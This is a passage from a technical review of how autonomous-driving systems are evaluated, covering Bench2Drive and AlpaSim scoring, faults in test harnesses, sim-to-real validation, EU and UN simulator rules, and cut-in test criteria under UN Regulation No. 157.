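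AlpaSim's challenge uses a harsher rule. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise, the score is the car's progress divided by 80% of the human driver's, capped at 1. The car that hit a vehicle would get 0, and one that stopped at 60% of the human's distance would get 0.75. But the scoring program doesn't check traffic lights, so a car that ran a red light without hitting anything could still score 1.

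### Bench2Drive's short routes

Most recent papers on end-to-end driving report results on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes in CARLA. Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one hazard or difficult manoeuvre, drawn from 44 types. Bench2Drive also groups results into five abilities: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

*Bench2Drive* (2024) uses short routes because scores on long ones varied too much between runs. An older-style route can contain many hazards. Routes in the Longest6 v2 benchmark are 1 to 2 kilometres long and have 5 to 21 dangerous situations each, according to *CLEAR* (2026). Because the penalties multiply, three vehicle collisions reduce the score for such a route to 22, and a car that gets stuck at the second hazard is never tested on the rest. Short routes also make it clear which situation caused a failure.

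Bench2Drive's second main measure is the success rate, the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction. The cars that scored 42 and 60 both failed by this measure.

A driver can have a high Driving Score and still fail many routes, so the success rate helps to interpret the score. In a recent rerun, the SimLingo system had a Driving Score of 87.7 and a success rate of 71.2%, which means it failed more than a quarter of the routes. If each successful route contributed 100 points, the failed ones averaged about 57, which is close to the score for finishing with one vehicle collision.

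### Two versions of the same score

Two Driving Scores on Bench2Drive may not be comparable, because they may have been calculated under different rules. The original CARLA rules multiply the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's own rules relax the time limit and move slow driving into a separate measure called efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic. A car that completes a route with two slow-driving penalties and no other fault would score 49 under the CARLA rules and 100 under Bench2Drive's.

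Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's. The *Hydra-NeXt* paper gives both results for several other systems too.

| System | CARLA rules | Bench2Drive rules | Gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-NeXt | 65.89 | 73.86 | 7.97 | 198 |
| DriveAdapter | 42.91 | 64.22 | 21.31 | 70 |
| TCP-traj | 36.78 | 59.90 | 23.12 | 77 |
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 8.09 | 129 |
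| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 2.93 | 158 |

DriveAdapter and TCP-traj, the two slowest systems in the table, gained more than 20 points, while the faster ones gained 8 or less. This suggests that the slow-driving penalty accounts for much of the difference, but the table doesn't separate its effect from that of the time limit. The rule change also reverses the order of UniAD and VAD and shrinks Hydra-NeXt's lead over DriveAdapter from 23 points to less than 10.

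### Flaws in the test harness

The test harness is the software that connects a driving system to the simulator and calculates the scores. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found several faults in Bench2Drive's harness.

A fault in Bench2Drive affects its comfort score. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within limits taken from nuPlan. The limits are meant for data with ten measurements per second and angles in radians, but CARLA produces 20 measurements per second and angles in degrees. The harness doesn't convert them, so it calculates jerk as twice its true value and turning rate as about 57 times its true value. As a result, nearly every segment in which the car moves fails. A stationary car passes every segment, however long it stands there.

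Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran eight systems on all 220 routes and found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort scores and time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD were stationary almost half the time and had the two highest comfort scores. Correcting the calculations reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stopped car still earned points. Dividing each route into 100 sections of equal length, instead of dividing the drive by time, reduced it to 0.06.

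Researchers have drawn conclusions from the original comfort measure. Under that measure, systems with higher Driving Scores scored lower on comfort, which suggested that handling hazards well required harsh driving. With the corrected measure, that relationship disappeared among systems driving at similar speeds, although eight systems are too few to rule out a weaker one. The *Hydra-NeXt* paper attributes its system's low comfort score to frequent braking, but the system may have scored low just because it spent less time standing still.

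A second fault is in the controller that Bench2Drive supplies for systems that output a trajectory. The controller calculates one steering angle from the system's plan and another towards the next target on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its planned path. This rule was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the system's steering in more than half of the frames. The override can hide a system's tendency to drift and can cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

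The harness also places route targets farther ahead than the training data does. The next target was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in training, compared with 65 metres in UniAD's test drives.

The table shows the Driving Scores after the researchers corrected the steering and then also the targets. It includes a car that ignores all its sensors and drives towards the next target at a constant 5 metres per second.

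| System | Original harness | System's own steering | Own steering and corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed | 48.57 | – | – |

UniAD's score fell sharply without the controller's help, while VAD's barely changed. The constant-speed car came within 5 points of both systems in the original harness because the routes are short and a car that reaches the end after hitting one vehicle still scores 60.

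These tests used only ten of the 220 routes, so a single collision can change the average by 4 points, and the differences between the three scores in the first column mean very little. UniAD's drop is too large to explain this way, but the ten routes may still exaggerate it. On all 220 routes, with both corrections, UniAD scored 37.58, down from a published 45.81, and VAD scored 46.18, up from 42.35. UniAD's loss on the full set is therefore about 8 points, compared with 27 on the ten routes, although the published and corrected scores come from separate runs.

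Only two of the eight systems, UniAD and VAD, used the default controller, so this fault doesn't affect the strongest results. But researchers most often use these two as baselines for new systems.

Other problems are less well documented. The *Hydra-NeXt* paper reports that vehicles in Bench2Drive disappear at random, so a plan that would hit one of them may count as safe. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues note that HUGSIM runs the car in closed loop but, like NAVSIM, scores the planned trajectories instead of the path the car took.

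### What the top scores mean

AlignDrive has the highest Driving Score on the public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, 89.07, but the leaderboard is incomplete. In the rerun by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, TFv6, which drives from camera and lidar data, scored 94.47. PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives the true positions of all road users from the simulator, scored 96.59. AD-MLP, the small Baidu network that did well on nuScenes without using cameras, is last on the leaderboard with 18.05.

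TFv6 scores only about 2 points below a driver with perfect information, so the benchmark has little room left to show improvement. But TFv6 still failed about one in seven routes (it completed 85.9% successfully), which would be unacceptable in a real car. Each route is only roughly 150 metres long and tests one situation that was similar to examples in the training data.

The order near the top is also uncertain. The systems in second, third and fourth place on the leaderboard score 86.87, 86.77 and 86.28, and repeating a test can change a score by more than the gaps between them. Orion, for example, has 77.70 on the leaderboard but scored 75.33 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran it. Part of this difference may come from chance events in the simulation. Retraining the same network with different random starting values adds more variation.

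Gao and colleagues measured how much retraining alone changed their system's score before they compared versions of it. Scores on their 433 AlpaSim scenes had a standard deviation of 0.009 across training runs. They decided to ignore differences below 0.020 when they had three runs of each version, and below 0.034 when they had only one. Several apparent gains and losses fell below these limits. Few papers on driving set such a limit in advance. They also acknowledge that they used these scenes to choose their final system, which tends to make its score on them a little too high.

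### Tests with unfamiliar situations

One response to saturation is to test systems on situations they haven't encountered in training. Fail2Drive contains 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one uses a standard CARLA situation and the other changes it in a specific way. For example, an animal may replace a pedestrian crossing the road, or hay bales may block the road completely. Developers are not allowed to train on the changed routes.

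Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven trained systems three times each. Their success rates were on average 22.8% lower than on the standard routes. The table shows the four strongest systems and a rule-based expert.

| System | Success rate, standard routes | Success rate, changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
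| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The expert's results show that nearly all the changed routes can be completed. Comparing the expert with the other drivers isn't fair, though, because it knows the true state of the simulation and the researchers extended its rules to handle the new situations.

Some of the failures show what the systems had learned. PlanT 2.0, a newer version of the planner that Schreier and colleagues used in their detector test, receives the true position of every object. It handled one type of roadworks perfectly until the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. It then failed every time, even though it still received the sign's position. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for obstacles in general. In another test, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four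 systems failed completely, including TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall.

A score that combines the success rate and the Driving Score fell by about 7% when systems only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead, but by 54% when they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane. Many systems continued along the lane instead. A benchmark that repeats situations from the training data can't detect this failure.

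In May 2026, a group at Peking University released HiDrive, a benchmark that widens the definition of good driving. In *HiDrive*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that existing benchmarks cover little more than avoiding collisions and obeying basic rules. Their scenarios include pulling over for the police, slowing down beside a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians, and driving with a partly blinded camera. Each drive receives a legal score and an ethics score in addition to the usual ones. The benchmark has 330 routes of about 150 metres, with 94 scenarios grouped into 30 abilities, and uses a newer version of CARLA's game engine with more realistic lighting.

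In some of these scenarios, the correct action depends on the country. In one, an ambulance approaches from behind while the car is waiting at a red light, and the car may have to cross the stop line to let it through, which is legal only in some countries. A benchmark has to choose one rule to calculate a score, so a system designed for a different country could lose points for following that country's laws.

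### Ranking systems by the scenes they pass

The 2026 AlpaSim challenge deals with saturation and memorisation in another way. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge*, the organisers run every entry themselves, on scenes that the competitors can't see. They publish a safety measure and a Policy Capability Score, which they calculate using item response theory, a method from educational testing.

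Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of the questions at the same time. In this case, the systems are the test-takers and the scenes are the questions. In a standard version of the model, the probability that a system passes a scene is

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the scene's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the scene separates strong systems from weak ones. If a scene has an *a* of 3, a system half a unit above its difficulty passes 82% of the time and one half a unit below passes 18% of the time. With an *a* of 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, so the result is close to a coin toss and says little about either system.

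When the program estimates a system's ability, results from scenes with a high *a* count for more. A plain average gives the same weight to a scene that separates good drivers from bad ones as to a scene in which success is mostly luck. Researchers can also use the model to compare systems that drove different sets of scenes, if the sets overlap enough.

The method ranks systems but doesn't measure how safe they are. *Lao Siji* came third with a Policy Capability Score of 2497, but that number doesn't indicate how often the car would crash. If every system fails a scene, such as one where a child runs into the road, that scene can't affect the ranking, even though a regulator would want to know about it first.

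Training in the simulator can matter more than the choice of ranking method. On the 433 scenes that Gao and colleagues used for development, all four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim scored zero at least half the time. One of them, DrivoR, had the best NAVSIM v2 score on the March 2026 leaderboard but scored zero on 217 scenes. *Lao Siji* and the organisers' network had both trained on drives in AlpaSim. *Lao Siji* scored zero on about 35 scenes and the organisers' network on 63. The other four scored low partly because AlpaSim's images and controls differed from those they had trained with.

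The order changed again in HUGSIM, where none of these systems had trained. WA-JEPA, which had failed 245 of the AlpaSim scenes, scored 0.461, level with *Lao Siji* at 0.460. Both simulators rebuild real streets from recordings, yet the large gap between these two systems in AlpaSim almost disappeared in HUGSIM.

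## Whether simulated results hold on the road

AlpaSim and HUGSIM gave different estimates of how far one system was ahead of another, so at most one of them can have measured the difference that would appear on a real street. Engineers call the difference between performance in simulation and on the road the *sim-to-real gap*. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and describes two ways it can mislead testers. If the simulator is easier than reality, the car passes tests it would fail on the road, which gives false confidence. If the simulator produces failures that don't occur in reality, engineers waste time investigating them.

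### Images and vehicle dynamics

A simulation can differ from the road in the images that reach the driving system, in how the car responds to its controls, and in how other road users behave. Engineers can check each difference separately.

To check rendered images, researchers take a real camera frame, render the same scene from the same position, and run the same network on both. If the detections or the planned path change, the rendering is responsible. This is more informative than comparing pixels, because a network may ignore differences that people notice and react to ones they miss. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images can look alike but produce different internal representations in a network. Cao and colleagues used this kind of comparison to check the rendered images in NAVSIM v2.

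Comparing a rendered image with a real one requires a real image taken from the same position. If the simulated car swerves across the road, there is usually no real image from its new position.

To check the vehicle dynamics, engineers can replay the steering and braking commands from a logged drive and see whether the simulated car follows the recorded path. If the simulated brakes are 10% too strong, a car that should brake from 36 km/h at 6 metres per second squared stops about 0.8 metres too early, so the simulation could show a near miss where the real car would hit a pedestrian.

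The errors can be much larger in extreme manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real vehicle. The simulator's peak sideways acceleration was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, while its peak roll (how far the body leans) was only about a tenth. Part of the difference in acceleration probably comes from speed, since the real vehicle reached 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one 12.8. On the same curve, sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the speed difference alone would account for a factor of about five. But it can't explain the simulator's lower roll, because a faster turn should make a vehicle lean more. Measures of the path's geometry carried over directly. A tester could therefore use this simulator to study the shape of a manoeuvre, but not to judge whether the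 vehicle might tip over.

### A realism score for traffic

Simulated traffic is harder to check because a driver in a given situation could reasonably do several things, so distance from the recorded path is a poor measure here too. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines simulated traffic as realistic when it matches the whole distribution of human behaviour.

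In the challenge, a traffic model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next 8 seconds, with up to 128 road users. The scoring program takes nine measurements, such as speed, distance to the nearest object, time to collision and whether a road user leaves the road. For each measurement, it turns the 32 versions into a histogram and looks up how probable the recorded behaviour was:

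*m* = exp((1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*)

where *p* is the histogram's probability for the value recorded at each time step, and *T* is the number of steps. If a car's recorded speed had a probability of 0.4 at half of the steps and 0.1 at the other half, *m* would be 0.2. The final score is a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and road departures count double.

A model that keeps every road user at a constant velocity scored 0.287, and the best entry in 2023 scored 0.645. Submitting 32 copies of the real recording scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling. Even the real recording scores below 1 because the histogram ignores timing, so a car that drives at several speeds during the 8 seconds spreads the probability across all of them. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a rule-based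 traffic simulator, scored 0.653 in the 2024 edition, below the best learned models. Scores from different editions may not be comparable.

A high score is weak evidence that the simulated traffic is suitable for safety tests. Waymo's recordings contain few near-crashes, and several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions. Real drivers are sometimes distracted, and in a realistic simulation a bad automated driver should sometimes hit other vehicles. Montali and colleagues warn that removing collisions after the fact could also hide those the ego vehicle caused, which would make its driving look better than it was.

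The challenge also cannot include the pedestrian behind the van, because models simulate only the road users recorded at the start of the 8 seconds. Entrants supply the ego vehicle's behaviour as well, so the challenge doesn't test how their simulated traffic reacts to an unfamiliar driving system. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the challenge evaluates only some of the road users, favouring those with long recordings. The paper adds rates of collisions, road departures and rule violations for all moving road users.

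### Three claims about a simulator

A developer may claim that a simulation looks right, that it ranks systems correctly, or that it gives the right failure rate. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It looks right | A network responds similarly to real and rendered images, and the traffic has a high realism score | The car may still drive differently |
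| It ranks systems correctly | Several systems drive in simulation and on the road and finish in the same order | Every system may fail far too often, or too rarely |
| It gives the right failure rate | The same system drives matched situations in both settings, sampled as they occur on the road, with similar numbers of failures | The rate may not hold for new software or a different city |

Suppose three systems fail in 2%, 4% and 6% of situations in simulation and in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% on the road. The simulator ranks them correctly, but its failure rates are ten times too high. The matching ranking is also weak evidence, since three systems would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a paper on robots, checks whether simulated success rates are close to real ones, but gives more importance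 to whether the simulator preserves the ranking and whether the same kinds of change cause failures in simulation and in reality.

A simulator can also predict the right overall failure rate but be wrong about which scenarios the system fails in. This table shows results for a hypothetical system in 100 scenarios, each run in simulation and on a track.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
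|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 1 | 4 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 91 |

The failure rate is 5% in both settings, but the simulator missed four of the five real failures and raised four false alarms. The rates match because the numbers of misses and false alarms happened to be equal, which might not be true for the next version of the software. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks to include complete tables like this one and to report routine scenarios separately from those near the boundary between passing and failing, where even a small timing error can change the result.

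Such tables need many paired runs. If 100 scenarios pass in simulation and all 100 also pass on the track, the true share of false passes could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Most research concerns the first claim. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception results, while 34 reported collisions or other safety outcomes. Only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates, and only three covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Even those three may not have traced how an image error changes the driving and then the test result.

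### The same system in both settings

The most direct evidence comes from running the same driving system in simulation and in reality. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested an end-to-end system in a real setting, a standard simulator, and a simulator that used Gaussian splatting to render images from a reconstruction of the real scene. The system drove three times in each. Its paths in the reconstructed scene were closer to the real ones than those in the standard simulator, and its steering was stable in every run. This supports the idea that more realistic images lead to more realistic driving, but the results are preliminary, and three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

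A measure that predicts driving well in simulation may predict it less well on real roads. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* compared open-loop scores with Driving Scores in simulation and on real routes. In simulation, the best predictor was an error measure weighted by uncertainty. On longer, ordinary real routes, the unweighted error in the driving commands correlated more strongly with the Driving Score than its weighted version did.

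Using several simulators doesn't remove the need to compare simulated results with physical tests. If two simulators share a flaw, such as missing glare from a low sun, their results will agree but be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that studies of combined simulators haven't established that results match physical tests when the simulators agree.

### Sharpening a road estimate with simulation

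An imperfect simulator can still be useful if engineers know how its results relate to real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use this relationship to estimate an average on the road from fewer road tests. They pair each road event with a simulated rerun of the same event, then simulate many more events that have no road measurement for the current system. The estimate is

mean(*F* − *βG*) + *β* × mean(*G*′)

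where *F* is the road measurement, *G* is the simulated measurement for the same event, *G*′ is the measurement in the additional simulations, and *β* is a weight calculated from the paired events. The weight is close to zero if simulation and road are unrelated. Statisticians call this method *control variates*.

For example, engineers might want to know how closely a car passes other vehicles at intersections. In 100 road events, the average closest distance is 10 metres, and the simulator gives 10.5 for the same events. In thousands of additional simulated events, the average is 9.5 metres. The 100 road events therefore seem to have been about a metre roomier than usual. With a weight *β* of 0.9 on that difference, the corrected estimate is 10 − 0.9 × (10.5 − 9.5), or 9.1 metres. If the simulator always adds half a metre, that error appears in both simulated averages and cancels out.

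The variance of the estimate, with the best choice of *β*, is

(1/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × Var(*F*)

where *n* is the number of paired events, *k* is the number of additional simulations, and *ρ* is the correlation between the road and simulated measurements. If *ρ*² is 0.5 and *k* is very large compared with *n*, the bracket comes to 0.5. The variance halves, as if the engineers had run twice as many road tests. The confidence interval becomes about 29% narrower, because its width depends on the square root of the variance. With only as many additional simulations as road events, the variance would fall by just a quarter.

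Luo and colleagues tried the method on three pairs of platforms, only one of which compares a simulated car with a real one.

| Cheap measurement | Expensive measurement | Correlation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop simulation in nuPlan | Closed-loop simulation in nuPlan | 0.79 (displacement error near long vehicles) | 350 closed-loop runs are as informative as 715 |
| Reconstructed road scenes | Real drives on the road | 0.995 (closest distance to another vehicle at intersections) | 138 road events are as informative as 807 |
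| Simulated four-legged robot | Real four-legged robot | 0.07 (error in following speed commands) | No useful saving |

A small model trained to predict the robot's real error from the simulated error and the speed command raised the correlation to 0.62, and 145 tests became as informative as 200. Training it used up 50 of the 200 paired tests, which can cancel the benefit if paired data are scarce.

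The road result is impressive, but it comes from a developer. The lead researchers work at NVIDIA and used an internal simulator. They measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and to the centre of the lane, not crashes. The correlation may be so high because the simulator rebuilt each scene from the log of the real drive, and the same driving policy controlled the car both times. If the simulated car roughly retraces its real path, it will pass the other vehicles at roughly the same distance. The experiment doesn't show how well the simulator would predict the behaviour of new software, which might take a different path.

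### Failures that the simulator never produces

Suppose a car has two kinds of failure, equally common and both rare. In one, the car brakes too late, and the simulator reproduces every case. In the other, low sun blinds the camera, and the simulator reproduces no cases because it doesn't model glare. If the simulator also produces no failures that don't happen on the road, the squared correlation between simulated and real failures is almost exactly 0.5, the value in the example above.

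The variance halves again, but all of the improvement comes from the late braking, because unlimited simulation can determine how often that happens. The estimate of how often glare causes failures still depends entirely on the road tests, however many simulated runs are added. If glare were the only cause of failure, the simulated result would always be zero and the method couldn't reduce the variance.

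A small set of road tests can miss the problem. If glare causes a failure in one of every 10,000 events, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 road events will include no glare failures. The engineers would see none on the road or in simulation, and the calculated confidence interval would be too narrow because the formula relies on the road events to show where the simulator is wrong.

The same problem affects crashes in general. To estimate the correlation between simulated and real crashes, engineers need real crashes among the paired events, and those are their scarcest data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, serious events. It also assumes that the events are a random sample of the driving of interest, but developers often collect unusual ones.

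### What regulators require of a simulator

Annex III of the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving requires the manufacturer to show that its *toolchain*, the programs and models behind its virtual tests, is credible for those tests. EU rules don't prescribe a simulator. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the annex but left the toolchain requirements unchanged.

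The manufacturer must first document the toolchain's purpose, its assumptions and the limits of its validity. The manufacturer must also check the code for errors, estimate numerical errors, and vary the inputs to find which ones affect the results most. If the models include randomness, the manufacturer must measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

The manufacturer next validates the simulation against real data, using scenarios that cover as much as possible of the operational design domain (ODD) being tested virtually. It then compares simulated and real values such as detection rates, positions over time, time to collision and when braking begins. It can validate the sensor model, the vehicle model or the integrated system, depending on the toolchain's purpose. Validating only the vehicle model would give little evidence about how the camera software behaves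 in simulation.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to propose a tolerance for the difference between simulation and reality and justify it for the purpose of the test, but sets no maximum. This is sensible, since an error of half a metre matters more when a car passes a cyclist than when it chooses a lane on an empty motorway. However, two manufacturers could justify different tolerances for similar tests, which would make their simulated results hard to compare.

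The manufacturer must also calculate how uncertainty in the data and models affects the result, and add a safety margin where necessary. In the pedestrian example, physical tests might show that the car brakes at between 5.5 and 6.5 metres per second squared and that its response time varies by a tenth of a second either way. From 10 metres per second, weak brakes add about 0.8 metres to the nominal braking distance of 8.3 metres, and a slow response adds another metre. If the simulated car stops 1.5 metres short of the pedestrian, the real one could still hit her, so the manufacturer would have to require a gap of more than 1.8 metres in simulation.

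All of this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the manufacturer gives to the approval authority and keeps up to date. The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of its own. The manufacturer must also store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification. Versions matter because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, an update can bring a simulator closer to reality in some conditions and further away in others.

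The EU's approach drew on UN work on a test method, which the UN vehicle forum endorsed in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving* (2022). The forum's global rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a post by a company that sells simulation software, describes a draft that would require manufacturers to document assumptions and sources of uncertainty and explain any differences between simulated and real results. An amendment proposed two weeks before the forum met would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they find the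 evidence unconvincing.

A toolchain can pass such an assessment for only a narrow purpose. For example, Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests requires physical checks of the model but permits idealised perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that passing it doesn't establish that a car's perception is robust.

Regulators have not yet agreed on how far virtual tests could replace physical ones across UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open issues at a workshop on the question included levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins.

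## How scenario-based tests are built and judged

Even tests in a realistic simulator can miss a car's worst faults if they leave out the situations that expose them. Waiting for those situations to occur in ordinary driving takes an impractical number of miles. PEGASUS, a German research project on highly automated driving, therefore developed a method for choosing them in advance, as *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. Engineers list the situations a car should handle, turn each one into tests, and decide beforehand what counts as a failure.

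### From "a car cuts in" to a test file

The method describes each situation at three levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*. The ranges and values in this table are illustrative.

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description in words | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the ego vehicle's lane |
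| Logical scenario | A range or probability distribution for each parameter | Ego speed 60 to 130 km/h; other car 5 to 70 km/h slower; gap 5 to 60 metres; sideways speed 0.3 to 2 metres per second |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Ego speed 108 km/h; other car 72 km/h; gap 23 metres; sideways speed 1 metre per second |

Engineers can run only the concrete scenario. The logical scenario tells them which other tests they could have run instead.

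According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), the PEGASUS method has five steps. Engineers turn expert knowledge and traffic recordings into logical scenarios, set requirements and pass criteria, store both in a database, assess the system, and compare the evidence with the claims in a safety argument. The database sorts scenario contents into six layers, which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists as the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes, movable objects and road users, the environment (such as weather), and digital information (such as maps). Engineers run ordinary scenarios in simulation and critical ones on a test track as well.

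The international standard ISO 34502 uses the same three levels. Under it, developers identify risk factors, work out which critical scenarios they could lead to, and use those scenarios to check that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo applied a similar process.

Engineers exchange concrete scenarios in file formats from the standards organisation ASAM. An OpenSCENARIO file lists the actions of each road user in order, and an OpenDRIVE file describes the road, its lanes and its signals. OpenSCENARIO doesn't include a driver model or detailed vehicle dynamics, so two simulators can play the same file differently.

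*BADAS-3.0* (November 2026), a paper on a single-camera driving model, uses OpenSCENARIO files to generate 356 pairs of scenarios from Euro NCAP's frontal-collision protocol and runs them in CARLA. A system passes a pair only if it avoids the collision and raises no false alarm, so it can't pass by braking for everything.

### Where scenarios come from

Experts can write scenarios before any driving data has been collected. At Waymo, they combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres and traffic controls. They then remove combinations that are outside the operational design domain (ODD) or can't lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. This method is systematic, but it covers only the factors the experts thought of.

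Crash records contain situations that have already hurt people. But police reports include little about how everyone was moving in the last few seconds before impact, and many minor crashes are never reported to the police. Studies that put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars provide some of this missing information, although they capture few crashes. The American study SHRP2 followed more than 3,000 drivers over two years. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes a search of SHRP2 data for dangerous cut-ins that found 685 events, three of which were crashes.

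Recorded traffic shows how people usually drive, which helps engineers set realistic parameter ranges. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, found 2,992 cut-ins in highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. None of the recordings contained a collision or a near-collision, so the researchers had to create dangerous test cases by combining real movements with artificially shortened gaps.

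An automated search uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Suppose a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead of the car and the gap shrinks to 6 metres. When the vehicle cuts in at 16 metres, the gap shrinks to 2. The search then tries 13 metres rather than 30. This takes far fewer runs than random testing to find failures, including some that no expert had in mind. However, each new version of the software leads the search to different scenarios, so Kusano and colleagues use a fixed set to compare releases and look for unknown failures by other means. As with adversarial traffic, engineers would also have to weight each scenario by its frequency to estimate how often the failures would happen on the road.

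### A cut-in under UN Regulation No. 157

Some test scenarios may be impossible to pass. *BADAS-3.0* includes a test built from 100 real dashcam incidents, and the drivers in the recordings passed only 44.9% of it. For the rest, a tester needs a way to decide which crashes a good driver would have avoided.

ISO 34502 allows two kinds of criterion. A developer can set a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, such as one event in a given number of hours, or require the system to avoid every crash that a reference driver model would avoid. This model is a formula or simulation of a competent human driver.

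*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses the second approach. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) makes "foreseeable" measurable by deriving parameter ranges from traffic data, so that manufacturers don't have to prepare for manoeuvres that almost never occur.

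For cut-ins, the regulation defines "preventable" with a formula. The system must avoid the collision if the time to collision is longer than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The measurement takes place when the other car's nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Two conditions apply: the other car must hold a steady, lower speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

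The formula describes a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In the concrete scenario from the table, the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The car closes 3.5 metres while it reacts and 8.3 metres while it brakes.

Suppose a system waits until the tyre reaches that line and then takes 0.5 seconds to brake at the same rate. With a gap of 12 metres, it hits the other car at a closing speed of 4 metres per second and fails the test. With a gap of 11 metres, it hits harder, at 5.3 metres per second, but that crash doesn't count as a failure under the formula because the time to collision was only 1.1 seconds. The system still has a general duty to minimise the risk in that case.

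### Two simulated drivers, two verdicts

Annex 3 of the regulation also describes two simulated drivers, as guidance on what a competent and careful human could prevent. A collision in the same cut-in can count as preventable under one but not the other.

The *careful and competent driver* notices a cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Its deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared.

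The *Fuzzy Safety Model* tries to anticipate. As soon as the other car moves sideways, it checks whether the two paths could cross and whether the gap is shorter than a safe distance. The main formula for that distance is

*d* = 0.75*u* + *u*²/(2 × 4) − *w*²/(2 × 7) + 2

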